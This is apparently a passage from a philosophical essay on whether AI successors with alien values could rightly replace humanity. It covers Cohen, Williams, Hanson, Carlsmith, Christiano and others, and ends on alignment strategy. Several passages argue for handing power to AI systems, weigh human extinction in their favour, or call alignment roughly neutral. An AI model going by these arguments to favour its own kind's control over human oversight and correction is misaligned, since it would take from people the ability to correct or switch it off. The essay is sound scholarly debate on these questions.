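4. So there is a reason against letting the heirs take over, even if their world would be somewhat better than ours.

A large enough improvement could outweigh this reason, because Cohen meant the bias to hold only within limits. He also called conservatism an expensive taste, because conservatives give up some value to keep things that have value.

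Cohen distinguished two ways of valuing something for more than the amount of value in it. You can value it as the particular thing it is. A traveller may want an ancient oak to go on standing, though she has no connection with it and will never return. You can also value something because of its relation to you. A man might keep his mother's chipped mug when he could buy a better one, without expecting anyone else to want it. Everyone, including humanity's heirs, would have a reason to regret its end if humanity is like the oak, but only those who belong to it would if it is like the mug.

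Nebel agrees that it is a mistake to care about value instead of the things that have it, but he doubts that this is enough to support the second premise. Suppose you value a dress because it belonged to Princess Diana, and you lose it while getting another of her dresses that is just as valuable in the same way. It isn't obvious that you have much to regret, even though you valued the first dress as more than a means to something else. Pleasant sensations are an even clearer case. They are good in themselves, but nobody has reason to prolong one when a better one is available.

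So something else must make certain things worth keeping, and philosophers disagree about what. *Warrants to conserve* (2021) finds traces of four answers in Cohen's work and criticises three of them.

*Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) suggests that people who want to maximise value can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. An exact copy of a medieval bridge would be worth less than the original, so anyone who swapped them would lose value. This explanation counts against the strange heirs at first, because a culture that began last year has very little history, but ten thousand years later it might have as much as ours has now.

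Travis Quigley also argues, in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024), that we become attached to things that make up part of our lives, even things of no great value, and that breaking these attachments is painful. This fits the mug example well. But it gives little reason to oppose slow drift, because people can lose their attachments over several generations without anyone suffering a painful break.

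Nebel proposes that some things are worth caring about for their own sake, and that we should want what is good for them. We then have reason to preserve such a thing when lasting longer would be good for it. This explains why we shouldn't kill a person to make room for a happier one. An early death is bad for the person who dies, but never existing would not have been bad for the happier person.

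Whether this principle protects humanity depends on whether things can go well or badly for humanity as a whole, as well as for its members. Nebel is inclined to think that things can go well or badly for ecosystems, friendships and works of art, though he doesn't insist on it. If this is true only of individuals, his principle protects everyone alive today but gives us no reason to object if people gradually stop having children and leave the world to the heirs.

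### Why people want what they value to outlast them

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler asked how you would react if you knew that you would live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid would destroy the Earth thirty days after your death. He expected most people to be horrified, and to find that many of their activities no longer seemed worth doing. A researcher working on a cancer treatment that might take fifty years would have little reason to continue. Scheffler also discussed the scenario in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody dies early but people can no longer have children, so the last generation grows old with no one to follow it. He concluded that much of what we do depends on our confidence that other people will live after us.

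Scheffler connects this with what it means to value something. As Nebel explains his view, valuing a thing involves seeing reasons to cherish and preserve it, so it would be odd to value a tradition without caring whether it lasted. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler adds that valuing involves attachment, and that we can be attached only to things we are acquainted with. People today can't be attached to the heirs' music, because nobody has written it yet.

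Both of Scheffler's stories end with nobody left, so we can't learn from them how people would feel if someone else came afterwards. Suppose human births stopped but conscious successors carried on. The cancer researcher's work would still be pointless unless the successors got cancer. A mathematician might be content, because the successors could use her theorems. Someone who writes love songs in Welsh may care a great deal about who is listening. In a reply published with Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Seana Shiffrin asked whether we should want to preserve the things we value or valuing itself. The successors would preserve valuing, since they would care deeply about things of their own.

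An account based on attachment also gives people less reason to resist drift as their attachments change. Nebel thinks he has some reason to preserve opera and Slavic literature, although he values neither, and that everyone has reason to preserve a great work of art even if no one has noticed its merit. Scheffler's account would give the contented descendants no such reason to keep the novels they don't read. Nebel also finds it plausible that people should eventually become loyal to a replacement, since nobody ought to stay loyal forever to whatever they first valued.

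Johann Frick, by contrast, argued in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017) that humanity is valuable for its own sake, as great works of art and wonders of nature are, and that we respond properly to this value by helping humanity survive. This differs from wanting as many happy people as possible. Someone who values tigers wants the species to last, but need not think that every extra tiger improves the world.

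In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen groups Frick with Cohen because both treat humanity as worth conserving. He contrasts them with writers who want to prevent extinction because it would rule out so many good lives. Those writers need not object to the strange heirs, who could supply any number of good lives, but Frick could object that the heirs are not humanity.

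It is less clear what humanity is. Frick imagined human generations that follow one another without knowing that any earlier generation existed, so each starts from nothing. The species survives, but *‘Humanity’* quotes him as saying that "a lot of what we mean by 'humanity' is lost". If he is right, humanity depends on memory and inheritance as well as biology. Successors who kept human languages, debated Aristotle's ideas and thought of us as their ancestors might then continue more of humanity than a human population that had forgotten everything. The strange heirs could still remember where they came from even though they don't share our values.

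### Loyalty to one's own species

In *The Human Prejudice*, Bernard Williams (2006) defended giving special consideration to human beings just because they are human. Critics call this speciesism, to suggest that it resembles racism. Some suspect that anyone who puts humans first must believe that humans matter most from the point of view of the universe. Williams answered that the universe has no point of view. He found it unsurprising that human beings matter more to us, and thought we need not claim anything more.

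If we hear that people are in a burning building, we send help without asking how intelligent they are. The main alternative to helping people because they are human is to base a being's claims on qualities such as rationality and self-awareness, and check whether each individual has them. Infants and people with severe dementia may fail this test. Williams also asked why those qualities should count. If they count because they matter to us, then being human should count too, for the same reason. If they count because a universe that contains them is simply better, we are again relying on the universe's point of view.

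Williams gave two replies to the comparison with racism. The first was that racists seldom treated race as a complete reason for anything. When they had to justify themselves, they made false claims about other people's intelligence or character, whereas "she's a human being" works as a reason without that support. The second was that other animals, unlike the victims of racism, can't speak for themselves or demand a justification, so the only question we face about them is how we should treat them.

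The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected in 2010 that people justify racism differently from favouring humans only by accident. Racists could have treated race as a basic reason, without offering excuses, and racism would have been no better. Christopher Grau replies in *A Sensible Speciesism?* (2016) that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually work, and that Williams admitted this doesn't prove that favouring humans isn't a prejudice. Grau's reply is fair to Williams, but it doesn't answer the comparison with racism. Williams's point about animals also doesn't apply to the strange heirs, who could speak for themselves and ask why they should count for less.

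Singer and Savulescu also dispute Williams's argument about impartiality. Some utilitarians tell us to correct our biases by imagining an observer who feels all the suffering in the world equally. Williams thought that anyone who really felt all that suffering would want to annihilate the planet. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher Williams chiefly criticised, replied that such an observer would also take account of the world's happiness. Grau doubts that this happiness would much console someone who felt every creature's pain. But judges can weigh an injury fairly without feeling it, so Williams's point may count only against one way of picturing impartiality.

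Williams accepted that intelligent newcomers would raise a new kind of question, and he ended his essay by imagining aliens who are benevolent, reasonable and far better than we are at running peaceful societies. They have found that too much cultural independence leads to trouble, so they will painlessly rid us of our prejudices and some of our customs. He expected people to divide into collaborators and resisters, with the resisters organising under a slogan such as "Defend humanity". He compared the resisters to Basques who defend their culture against assimilation. In his view, loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea that people can argue about like any other, and we already rely on it whenever we help someone just because she is human.

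Williams then considered a harder case, in which the aliens, who know our history well, conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until they remove us. People who want morality to rise above all loyalty to their own kind might have to agree with the aliens. If they hesitated, they couldn't be sure their hesitation wasn't another prejudice. Williams thought the only question left would then be "Which side are you on?"

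Singer answered in 2009 that he would be on the side that does what is right. He thought it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge would ever decide that humanity had to go. But if this were the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, he thought we should reject our tribal instincts and accept it. Savulescu wrote that we might have reason to save or create vastly superior lives instead of continuing the human line, though he added that self-interest could justify resisting. Grau objects that appealing to self-interest changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether people who reject loyalty to their species could give a moral justification for resisting.

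We could probably object to both groups of aliens in Williams's stories without any loyalty to humanity. Aliens who removed us would presumably have to kill people who want to live, which would be wrong whatever species those people belonged to. Aliens who only wanted to reform us would change people's minds without their agreement, which fails Carlsmith's conditions for acceptable influence. To see what loyalty adds, we need a case without killing or manipulation. Suppose each generation willingly had fewer children while the heirs who would replace humanity multiplied. Some people would still feel that their side was losing, and others would feel only a mild sadness. Williams's stories don't show which reaction is right.

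Savulescu's other main objection was that species membership is arbitrary, since it depends on chromosomes or on which creatures can interbreed. He argued that if we discovered that half the population was made of silicon instead of carbon, we probably wouldn't mind. Grau agrees about the silicon people, but he thinks "human" in everyday moral thought refers to a kind that we belong to, which people recognised long before they knew any genetics, and that our silicon neighbours would belong to it too. Tatiana Patrone's *In Defense of the 'Human Prejudice'* (2013) also defends Williams against his critics.

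Grau defends Williams against the charge that he cared about chromosomes, but his defense weakens loyalty to humanity as an objection to successors. If the silicon people count as human because they live as we do, then successors who grew up in our cities and went to school with our children might count too, whatever they were made of. Their descendants might stop counting only once they lived very differently from us.

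### Which changes the argument counts against

Cohen objects to the disappearance of valuable things, which is not the same as drift. A world could move very far from what people want by gaining strange new things while keeping all the old ones, and his argument would not apply. A government that deliberately demolished every old town would cause the kind of loss he had in mind, although this would not be drift. There can also be a loss without any frustrated wishes. The contented descendants don't miss long novels or lifelong friendships, but if these were worth keeping, their disappearance was still a loss.

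People can often keep a valuable thing without keeping it unchanged. A language starts to die when nobody may add words to it, and a friendship at fifty is different from the same friendship at twenty. In *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013) developed Cohen's remarks into an argument against using technology to enhance human beings. They concluded that this argument does not support a sweeping objection to enhancement, and that Cohen's view might even favour enhancements that help preserve people's valuable features.

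When change is slow, it can be hard to say whether one thing has replaced another. No generation in Italy stopped speaking Latin and took up Italian. Parents and children always understood each other, yet Cicero could not have followed Dante. We could say that Latin died, or that it is still alive but greatly changed. If the strange heirs grew out of human culture like this, with each generation learning from the one before, the third premise would be open to doubt, because humanity might never have ended. Many particular things, such as old songs, would have been lost along the way, but people have always forgotten songs, and few regard this as a catastrophe.

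A bias towards existing things also gives people reason to resist drift before it happens, but gives descendants who share it reason to defend the results. Suppose we could score whole societies, and we accepted a rule that we should replace one only if the new one scores at least 20 points higher. Ours scores 100, and we could turn it into one that scores 110 or one that scores 125. Under the rule, we should refuse the 110 and accept the 125. But if drift takes us to 110 before we decide, we should stay there, because 125 is now only 15 points better and going back would make things worse.

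Nebel makes a similar objection using one of Cohen's favourite examples of something worth preserving, All Souls College in Oxford, which has no undergraduates. He imagines that the college admits them, hosts children's birthday parties and becomes a Christian rock label. Cohen would surely have wanted the college to reverse these changes immediately if it could. But a principle that favours existing things gives some reason to keep the record label, if the label has any value, and no reason to bring back the old college. Scheffler's account handles this case better, because people might still be attached to the college as it was. That attachment could last for decades after a sudden change, but probably not for the centuries that slow drift takes.

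None of these views protects bad things as such. Cohen wanted to conserve what has value, and he didn't think injustice had any. Nebel's principle likewise gives no reason to preserve the Nazi Party, even if survival would be good for the party, because the party isn't worth caring about for its own sake. Cases that mix good and bad are harder. Some of the finest eighteenth-century music depended on patrons who lived off the work of serfs. Cohen could say that abolishing serfdom was right even though something valuable ended with those patrons' world. But people have to decide what is valuable before they can decide what to conserve, and they tend to find value in whatever they are used to. Defenders of unjust customs have often called them cherished traditions.

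### A reason for everyone or only for human beings

If a visitor from another galaxy could decide, before either existed, whether the Milky Way should contain humanity or the strange heirs, Cohen's argument would give her no reason to choose humanity, because it favours only things that already exist. If human beings existed when she arrived, she would have some reason to keep them, and if the heirs existed as well, she would have reason to keep both. So the argument shows at most that something is lost when one world gives way to the other, not that the heirs' world is worse than ours in itself.

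The views also differ over whether the visitor would have any reason at all:

| Why human things should last | Who defends this | Who has the reason | Does it remain once nobody cares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are valuable as the particular things they are | Cohen, and Frick for humanity as a whole | Everyone, including the heirs | Yes |
| Lasting longer would be good for them | Nebel | Everyone, including the heirs | Yes, if things can go well or badly for them |
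| People are attached to them | Scheffler, Quigley | Whoever is attached | No |
| They belong to our own species | Williams | Human beings | Doubtful |

The philosopher Toby Handfield, who asks how and when our species should end, thinks the most important reasons to delay extinction are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. Impartial reasons may also favour survival for a time, but he expects them eventually to favour ending the species. Our descendants could then face a tragic conflict between the two kinds of reasons. If he is right, people may be justified in wanting humanity to continue even if an impartial judge would not, much as a mother may save her own child first without thinking that her child matters more than anyone else's.

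In *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) sorts views about human extinction caused by superintelligence into three groups. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only because of how it happens, for instance because people die in terror. On further-loss views, it is also bad because of what it ends or prevents. Pro-extinctionists think it could be better than our survival. Cohen and Frick hold further-loss views, as do people who fear that extinction would deprive the universe of nearly all its value. But Cohen and Frick want something valuable to last, which doesn't require it to fill the galaxy.

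This allows a compromise in which human beings keep one planet and the strange heirs take everything else. The main threat would be competition for land and energy, as it was for the family in Duvenaud's story. The heirs might also preserve human things in the wrong way. They could keep a few thousand people in a reserve, where they spoke their old languages and performed their old songs for visitors. The species and many of its customs would survive, but people would no longer decide among themselves which customs to keep and which to give up. Cohen's argument gives us reason to preserve that practice too.

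## The argument that an unfamiliar future can be as good as ours

Loyalty to humanity gives people a reason to resist strange heirs only if those heirs belong to a different group. Robin Hanson doubts that they would, arguing in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023) that human-level AI systems will be our descendants. Natural selection favours creatures that help their descendants, so he thinks people who want to fight these systems for being strange are making an evolutionary mistake.

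Hanson uses "genes" to mean whatever shapes the behaviour of a creature and its descendants. These used to be mostly DNA, but he thinks most human genes have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. A Portuguese child, for example, gets her language, table manners and ideas of fairness from the people around her. Developers now train AI systems to express human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and curiosity, and those systems will help to build later ones. Our genes, in Hanson's sense, could therefore survive in AI systems after our DNA is gone.

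Hanson compares opponents of AI with people who want to stop anyone from leaving Earth. Space is so big that its settlers would eventually dominate those who stayed behind. Once both groups exist, it might make sense to support your own group. But before anyone leaves, all future settlers are descendants of people on Earth, so Earth has no rival. Hanson thinks AI systems will spread in the same way through the space of possible minds, of which human minds fill only a small part.

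But natural selection is a poor guide to what anyone should do. It favours having as many surviving children as possible, but a couple who want two children aren't making a mistake when they stop at two. The comparison with space also holds only if the settlers' lives will be worth caring about. If living in space turned people into machines that felt nothing, someone could oppose emigration without prejudice in favour of Earth.

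### Ancestors who would have disliked us

Hanson's argument from history doesn't depend on who counts as a descendant. He sets it out in a blog post, *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*:

1. Human beings can adopt an enormous range of cultures.
2. Over the last 100,000 years, cultures have changed greatly, at roughly the same pace as technology and the economy.
3. That pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.
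4. So our descendants will probably soon have very different values, even if nobody builds advanced AI.

If change became 50 times faster, a woman who lived to 80 would see as much change as 4,000 years would bring at today's pace. In old age, she might find the people around her as foreign as a Babylonian would find us, and they would be more powerful than her. Hanson thinks this is close to what people fear when they imagine a single AI system suddenly improving itself and taking over. He grants that one system would be less likely than a whole society to respect the property of the people it overtook. But he doubts it matters much whether successors come from "metal and math" or from parents.

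A reader pointed out that the AI story also differs in that everyone dies. That matters a great deal, but killing people would be wrong whatever the killers valued. So someone who fears only being killed has no objection to successors with strange values who take over peacefully.

Hanson also thinks people would have voted against most past changes if they had understood what was coming. He gives the example of nuclear power, which the public imagined vividly half a century ago and largely rejected. If change has been good on balance, that is partly because our ancestors didn't foresee it. He worries that AI now gives people such a clear view of what is coming that they will stop it.

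### The history of a single species

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Frank Lantz paraphrases two debates in which Hanson defended this argument. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that people's core values, such as enjoying their experiences, have changed much less than the ways they pursue those values. Hanson replied that ancient people cared much less about happiness than we do. On his account, foragers came to value authority and obedience when they took up farming, and growing wealth has partly reversed this change. We still obey our superiors at work, as farmers did, but at home we prefer democracy, travel and sexual freedom.

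The writer Zvi Mowshowitz thought that an ordinary person from ancient Greece or Egypt would get over the shock of our world and see a lot of good in it. She would welcome our longer lives and better houses, and on reflection she would also accept many of our values, including our rejection of slavery. Hanson listed things she would dislike, such as our neglect of her gods, our disrespect for elders and our preference for romance over duty to family. Mowshowitz answered that many old customs had practical purposes. For example, someone who worshipped Apollo for the benefits might not mind that we had stopped if she learned that worshipping him didn't bring any.

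Hanson and Mowshowitz could agree about the ancient Greeks and still disagree about AI. Mowshowitz would be mostly content with a galaxy run by the values of China in 2000 BC, but he doesn't infer that most possible futures are good, because he thinks past cultures were tolerable thanks to features that all human beings share. If so, the record of past cultures gives us reason to expect that we would find another human culture tolerable, but little reason to expect the same of a future without those features. This is the main objection to Hanson's argument, and Garfinkel made a similar concession about biology.

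Hanson expects AI systems to stay closer to us than this. He told Grace that companies will sell more AI systems if the systems act as though they share their customers' values. He thinks children acquire their parents' values largely through pressure to act as if they had them, and he sees no reason AI systems should be different. In *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, Carlsmith objects that Hanson moves too quickly from claiming that AI systems will fit into a human economy to claiming that they will have human-like values. A waiter, for example, can be charming for years to customers he despises. Pressure to behave well may shape children's values only because children already have human brains, which AI systems lack.

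Hanson also asked Grace what it takes to preserve a value. Someone who loves a particular song might not mind losing it if people still listened to hip-hop. That person might not mind losing hip-hop if there were still music, or even losing music if people still made something difficult and skilful that others enjoyed. Hanson could not find a principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answered that you have reason to preserve whatever you value.

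Her answer seems right, but it means people have to know what they value before they can tell how far a world has drifted. If they value particular songs, nearly every distant future has drifted, but if they value skilful work that somebody enjoys, the strange heirs' world may not have drifted at all.

### What follows if Hanson is right about history

Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's charge of prejudice in three steps:

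1. People who worry about AI fear future AI systems more than future humans. They expect AI systems to be more likely to kill, steal and seize power, and more likely to create a future with almost no value.
2. Neither expectation is true.
3. So the extra fear is arbitrary partiality towards our own group.

A reader questioned whether AI systems would form a group, arguing that clever people could unite against everyone else but don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. Another replied that AI systems could be just as dangerous to us without uniting.

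The argument from history supports the second step only by making future humans look worse. If our human descendants, left to themselves, would end up wanting things as pointless to us as paperclips, that would be no reason to worry less about AI. Carlsmith concludes that anyone who wants the future to have value should in that case try to exert more control over it.

Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values for us. Carlsmith considers this a poor test, because nearly everyone is glad to have their own values. If we carelessly created beings who wanted as much suffering as possible, they would also be glad we hadn't interfered. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad if they fully understood our world. Aristotle defended slavery. If we could show him why he was wrong, he would be relieved that he hadn't managed to preserve it, and the change would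 be no loss even by his standards.

Hanson can't rely on this answer, because he thinks reasoning has played little part in changing people's values. On his account, the Greeks might understand us completely and still be horrified. Carlsmith asks why we should follow their example if it leads to a future that would horrify us in the same way. But he shares some of Hanson's discomfort about controlling what later people value, and he thinks people who work on AI alignment should feel it too.

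According to Lantz, Hanson's own answer is that preventing large changes in values would be worse than allowing them, because it would require worldwide control. He fears that a civilisation under such control would never leave the solar system and would slowly decay. If those were the only options, he would choose strange descendants. He also thinks we should let our descendants decide what to become, just as it would have been a mistake for the engineers of 1960 to decide what all later computers could be like.

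However, on Hanson's account, values change mainly because some cultures survive and spread better than others, not because anyone decides to change them. If we left our descendants alone, competition between cultures, rather than their own choices, might determine their values. People who wanted their descendants to have a real choice might therefore try to limit that competition, which they could do without fixing anyone's values in place.

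### Whose preferences a utilitarian should satisfy

Total utilitarians, who judge an outcome by the sum of everyone's well-being, have a reason to accept strange successors that doesn't depend on history or descent. AI systems might use the world's resources to get what they want, or they might help humans get what humans want. If the AI systems are moral patients, satisfying their preferences counts as much as satisfying ours. Aligning AI with people in general would then determine whose preferences are satisfied without clearly changing the total, so a utilitarian might conclude that alignment is roughly neutral.

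An unfamiliar future might be worse than ours if aligned systems are more likely than unaligned ones to be conscious or to create other conscious beings. But both would probably learn from much the same human data, so it isn't clear why only the aligned ones would be conscious. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a very simple worm that lived over 530 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness arises fairly easily in complex minds, though perhaps only in minds that evolved in living bodies.

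People also do little to fill the world with happy creatures. Few are total utilitarians, birth rates are falling in much of the world, and people breed most farm animals to eat them. Even an AI system with a pointless goal might have a good life. If it were conscious, it might enjoy making paperclips as much as some people enjoy owning an expensive watch.

The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that if we could create artificial beings with better lives than ours, we should arrange for humanity to die out so that they could have the planet's resources. The claim that alignment is neutral is more modest, because it doesn't require the machines' lives to be better than ours.

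Critics of the neutrality claim think most of the value would come from people who deliberately try to create good lives. Such people could produce far more value from the same resources than people or machines pursuing other goals. Even if only a few humans used their resources this way, their efforts could matter more than everything the rest consumed. A defender can reply that an AI system's own happiness counts just as much when its motives are selfish. But a selfish being has less reason to create other happy beings, and those could vastly outnumber the selfish ones.

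One critic illustrated the difference with a simple model. Suppose there are a million possible sets of values, one of which is utilitarianism. Humanity holds 1,000 of them, including utilitarianism, and an aligned AI system gives them equal weight, so utilitarianism gets a thousandth of the total. An unaligned system holds S sets of values drawn at random from the million, also with equal weight. The chance that utilitarianism is among them is S in a million, and if it is, its share is 1/S:

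expected weight = (S / 1,000,000) × (1 / S) = 1 / 1,000,000

A utilitarian can expect the aligned system to give utilitarianism a thousand times as much weight as the unaligned one does, however many sets of values the unaligned one holds.

A defender of neutrality can object that the same reasoning applies to our grandchildren. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, and the next generation might abandon it, but few utilitarians worry about people having children. The critic answered that he would probably have more in common with future humans than with unaligned AI systems, because he shares much more of their background. But an AI system that learned from human writing would be more likely than a random draw to pick up utilitarian ideas, so the difference could be much smaller than a thousandfold.

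An economy of conscious machines could satisfy many preferences and still contain a great deal of suffering, because fear and stress might help the machines avoid mistakes in their work. But they could suffer in the same way if they worked for humans, so this possibility is not clearly a reason to prefer alignment.

### Having interests and wanting good things

*Philosophical Cyborg (Part 2)...or, The Good Successor* analyses a 2018 post by Paul Christiano, who asked which unaligned AI systems we should be happy to see flourish. He called an AI system a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than take a gamble with a 90 percent chance of an aligned system and a 10 percent chance of extinction. If extinction has zero value, a good successor must be worth at least 90 percent as much as an aligned system.

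Being a moral patient is different from wanting good things. A tyrant is a moral patient, so his toothache matters and a dentist should treat it, but that is no reason to let him rule a country. Conversely, a machine that felt nothing might still want every creature to thrive. Christiano thought that what an AI system wants matters more for the long-run future than whether it is a moral patient, because its wants would determine how it used all the resources under its control.

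Optimists may picture AI systems as children who will spread through the universe making their own strange kind of art. Christiano thought an automated PepsiCo, maximising some strange profit of its own, was an equally accurate picture. He also warned that developers will be able to make systems that seem to deserve sympathy, and that people who objected to giving such a system the universe might then look like moral monsters.

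But he didn't think every unaligned system would be a bad successor, and he supported this with a thought experiment. In it, we simulate evolution on an Earth-like planet, restarting as often as necessary, until it produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours. We then show its members the real world and let them take charge. They might be very unlike us, but they would have arisen in much the same way. If we think our own civilisation deserves a future, it is hard to explain why theirs doesn't.

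If every civilisation did this to avoid a 10 percent risk of extinction, each would give up its own world, and civilisations like it would receive worlds elsewhere. Selfish civilisations could cheat by accepting a new world while keeping their old one. To prevent this, we could first test whether the simulated people would hand over their own world in the same situation. If one civilisation in ten passed, we would need about ten simulations to find one that did. We might also be in such a simulation ourselves, so even selfish people would have some reason to be generous.

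Christiano knew that simulating evolution was a hopelessly impractical way to build AI. It could also be cruel, since a realistic simulation might contain creatures that really suffered from disease and predators. But the example shows that beings with alien origins could be good successors.

Some readers objected that a good successor must already share our values in some sense, because we would judge it by those values. This seems right, but the overlap could be very general. One reader suggested asking whether you could imagine wanting what the successor wants if you were different only in inessential ways. The strange heirs might pass this test if they cared about one another and about weaker creatures, even if we couldn't understand their art. They would probably fail it if they were indifferent to everyone else's suffering.

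If pressed, Christiano would have guessed that good successors could recover a quarter of the expected value that we would lose by building unaligned AI. He was very uncertain, and thought that further reflection might lower his estimate to zero or raise it above 90 percent. He still preferred aligned AI, because it would give people more time to think before they did anything irreversible.

### Moral truths that look alien

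A future might also seem strange to us because we are wrong about what is good. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a guest essay published by Forethought, proposes giving most important decisions to AI systems that reason about ethics and change their minds in response to good arguments. These systems might discover moral truths that look alien to us, much as the case against slavery would have to many people in the past.

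The essay compares three kinds of future. In an optimal world, people or AI systems pursue the right values. In a compromise world, they pursue a mixture of reasonable moral views. In an unguided world, which is more like ours, nobody pursues any particular moral view consistently. The author guesses that a compromise world would be worth less than 10 percent of an optimal one, and that an unguided world would be worth less than 10 percent of a compromise world. Together these guesses make the unguided world worth less than 1 percent of the optimal one, but neither is based on measurement.

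An example shows how much a moral mistake could matter. Total utilitarians count every life worth living as a gain, but on a rival critical-level theory, a new life adds value only if its well-being is above a certain level. Suppose that level is 10 and a trillion people each have well-being of 1. Total utilitarians would value this world at plus one trillion, while on the critical-level theory its value is minus nine trillion, because every life is 9 points below the required level. Philosophers don't agree on which theory is right, and Bentham's Bulldog doubts that people would act on a surprising answer even if AI systems gave them one.

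People might reasonably fear a future based on truths they find repellent. Bentham's Bulldog replies that the alternatives aren't reassuring either. People could fix their present values forever, but that would be like the ancient Egyptians forcing their values on every later society. Otherwise, values will keep drifting, probably towards those that spread most easily. They will become alien in that case anyway, so it would be better if they also became more accurate.

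This reply doesn't show that all drift is equally bad, because values can change a little or a lot, and people might protect a few of them while letting the rest change. Bentham's Bulldog would allow this near Earth and let the AI systems decide what happens farther away. That compromise accommodates people who prefer their present values, but it doesn't prove them wrong.

Some people might also accept that there are moral truths but not care about them. Bentham's Bulldog thinks few people hold this position, and compares it to drinking from a glass you don't know is poisoned. You have a reason not to drink, because you wouldn't want to if you knew more. Likewise, if there are moral truths, they describe roughly what we would care about if we thought more deeply. If there are none, the AI systems should pursue a compromise among the views people would hold after reflection. But many people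 care more about a particular forest or family than about whatever turns out to be best, and it isn't clear that they are mistaken.

People would also struggle to tell whether an AI system had found a moral truth. Bentham's Bulldog would not hand over power until AI systems were aligned, did philosophy better than the best humans and had proved themselves in smaller tasks, such as running a company. We would then ask them whether their conclusions were objectively true. Human philosophers could check some of their reasoning, but they would be least able to check it where AI systems understood things that people can't, and that understanding is supposed to make the handover worthwhile.

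This argument does not defend undirected drift. Bentham's Bulldog fears a future in which amoral, profit-maximising AI systems control most of the world's resources. The strange heirs' world would count as a success only if their values came from good reasoning or agreed with its conclusions. If competition alone had produced those values, they would be right only by coincidence.

### What people owe to beings with other values

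Even if the heirs' world would be worse than ours, people wouldn't be entitled to prevent it by any means they liked. In *Being nicer than Clippy* (named after an imaginary AI system that wants to turn everything into paperclips), Carlsmith imagines kind, law-abiding people whose main wish is to make paperclips. They keep neat stacks of paperclip boxes in their gardens. A liberal society would have no more reason to interfere with them than with stamp collectors.

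Suppose that they work so hard and cooperate so well that they gradually acquire most of the world's wealth. They cheat nobody, and everyone else gets richer too, much as many aristocrats did while their class declined. The rest of humanity keeps plenty of secure property, but most of the future's resources become paperclips.

Carlsmith would still consider this a catastrophic waste, but he distinguishes it from a future in which the paperclip makers kill their neighbours and take their belongings. The neighbours could use force to defend themselves against murder. If the paperclip makers merely reach distant galaxies first, they have claimed territory that belonged to nobody. Other people may compete for it, but they can't justify violence as defence against an invasion.

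Carlsmith thinks we should give some weight to what other beings want, even when we don't share their values. We shouldn't kill or enslave them, and we should help them on their own terms when we can do so with little sacrifice. If AI systems with moral claims already live among us, they should probably have some influence over our shared society. Having different values isn't a good enough reason to exclude them, because that standard would also exclude many humans. But he thinks tolerance has limits, and that someone who wants to torture others in her garden has no right to be left alone.

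The strange heirs would owe us the same consideration. If they gained power peacefully and left people with secure lives, those who disliked the result could regret it and try to persuade the heirs to change, but they would have no grounds for treating them as invaders.

### What the heirs would have to be like

The strange heirs are conscious and flourishing by definition, but this alone doesn't satisfy all the arguments in their favour:

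| Why their world could be as good as ours | What must be true of the heirs | Are they like this by definition? |
|---|---|---|
| They are our descendants, and human values would have changed anyway | They carry on much of our culture, or differ from us no more than distant human descendants would | No, they could have an entirely different origin |
| Their preferences count as much as ours | They are moral patients, and the total well-being in their world is at least as great as it would be in ours | Partly, because there may be too few of them |
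| They are good successors | They want good things for others as well as themselves | No, beings can flourish while treating others badly |
| They understand morality better than we do | Their values come from good reasoning or agree with its conclusions | No, their values could have come from competition |

The empty economy fails these tests unless we change our description of it. Hanson expects future AI systems to have real feelings, and he doesn't welcome a world without experience. He also thinks no evolutionary process would produce a machine that only wanted paperclips. According to Lantz, Hanson told Grace that customers who cared whether AI systems had experiences would buy ones that did, and guessed that people would pay at least 5 percent more for them. Grace thought that many might prefer a cook or chauffeur who felt nothing. If she is right, ordinary demand could push the economy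 towards one without experience.

Christiano and Bentham's Bulldog give even less support to the empty economy, which would contain no experiences. Christiano used the example of an automated PepsiCo to show why we shouldn't trust every successor, and if that company felt nothing, it would closely resemble the empty economy. Bentham's Bulldog hopes to fill the universe with happy digital minds, and the empty economy would have none.

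A utilitarian who values satisfied preferences could find something good in the empty economy only if machines can have preferences that count morally without feeling anything. Carlsmith is unusually open to treating sophisticated agents with respect even if they aren't conscious, partly because he doubts that our idea of consciousness is clear enough to decide who deserves respect. But he is talking about how we should treat such agents, and we could owe them respect even if a world containing only them would not be as good as ours.

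## What each answer implies for alignment strategy

People who disagree about whether drift is bad in itself may still have to agree on what kind of AI to build. Some proposals protect people's power and leave them to use it well or badly, while others aim for a good world with less emphasis on who runs it. Which strategy people choose therefore depends partly on why they think drift is bad, if they think it is bad at all.

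### Systems that do what their users want

Much alignment research aims at AI systems that try to do what their users want and let people correct them or switch them off. Correction matters because instructions are easy to get wrong. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes correction as a repeated game in which designers give a machine a goal, see what goes wrong when the machine pursues it, and write a better goal. If a factory robot goes to the wrong place, they can fix its instructions, provided it hasn't already broken expensive equipment or injured someone.

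Anyone who thinks that only the loss of control is bad has an obvious reason to want AI systems that follow their instructions. But Kulveit and colleagues stress that the world could still drift from human preferences even if every system did so. In an invented example, ten firms in a town each earn 100 while they employ people. A firm that replaces its staff with machines earns 20 more, but its former staff then buy less, which costs each of the ten firms 5. The firm therefore gains 15, while the other nine lose 45 between them. Once all ten have replaced their staff, each earns only 70.

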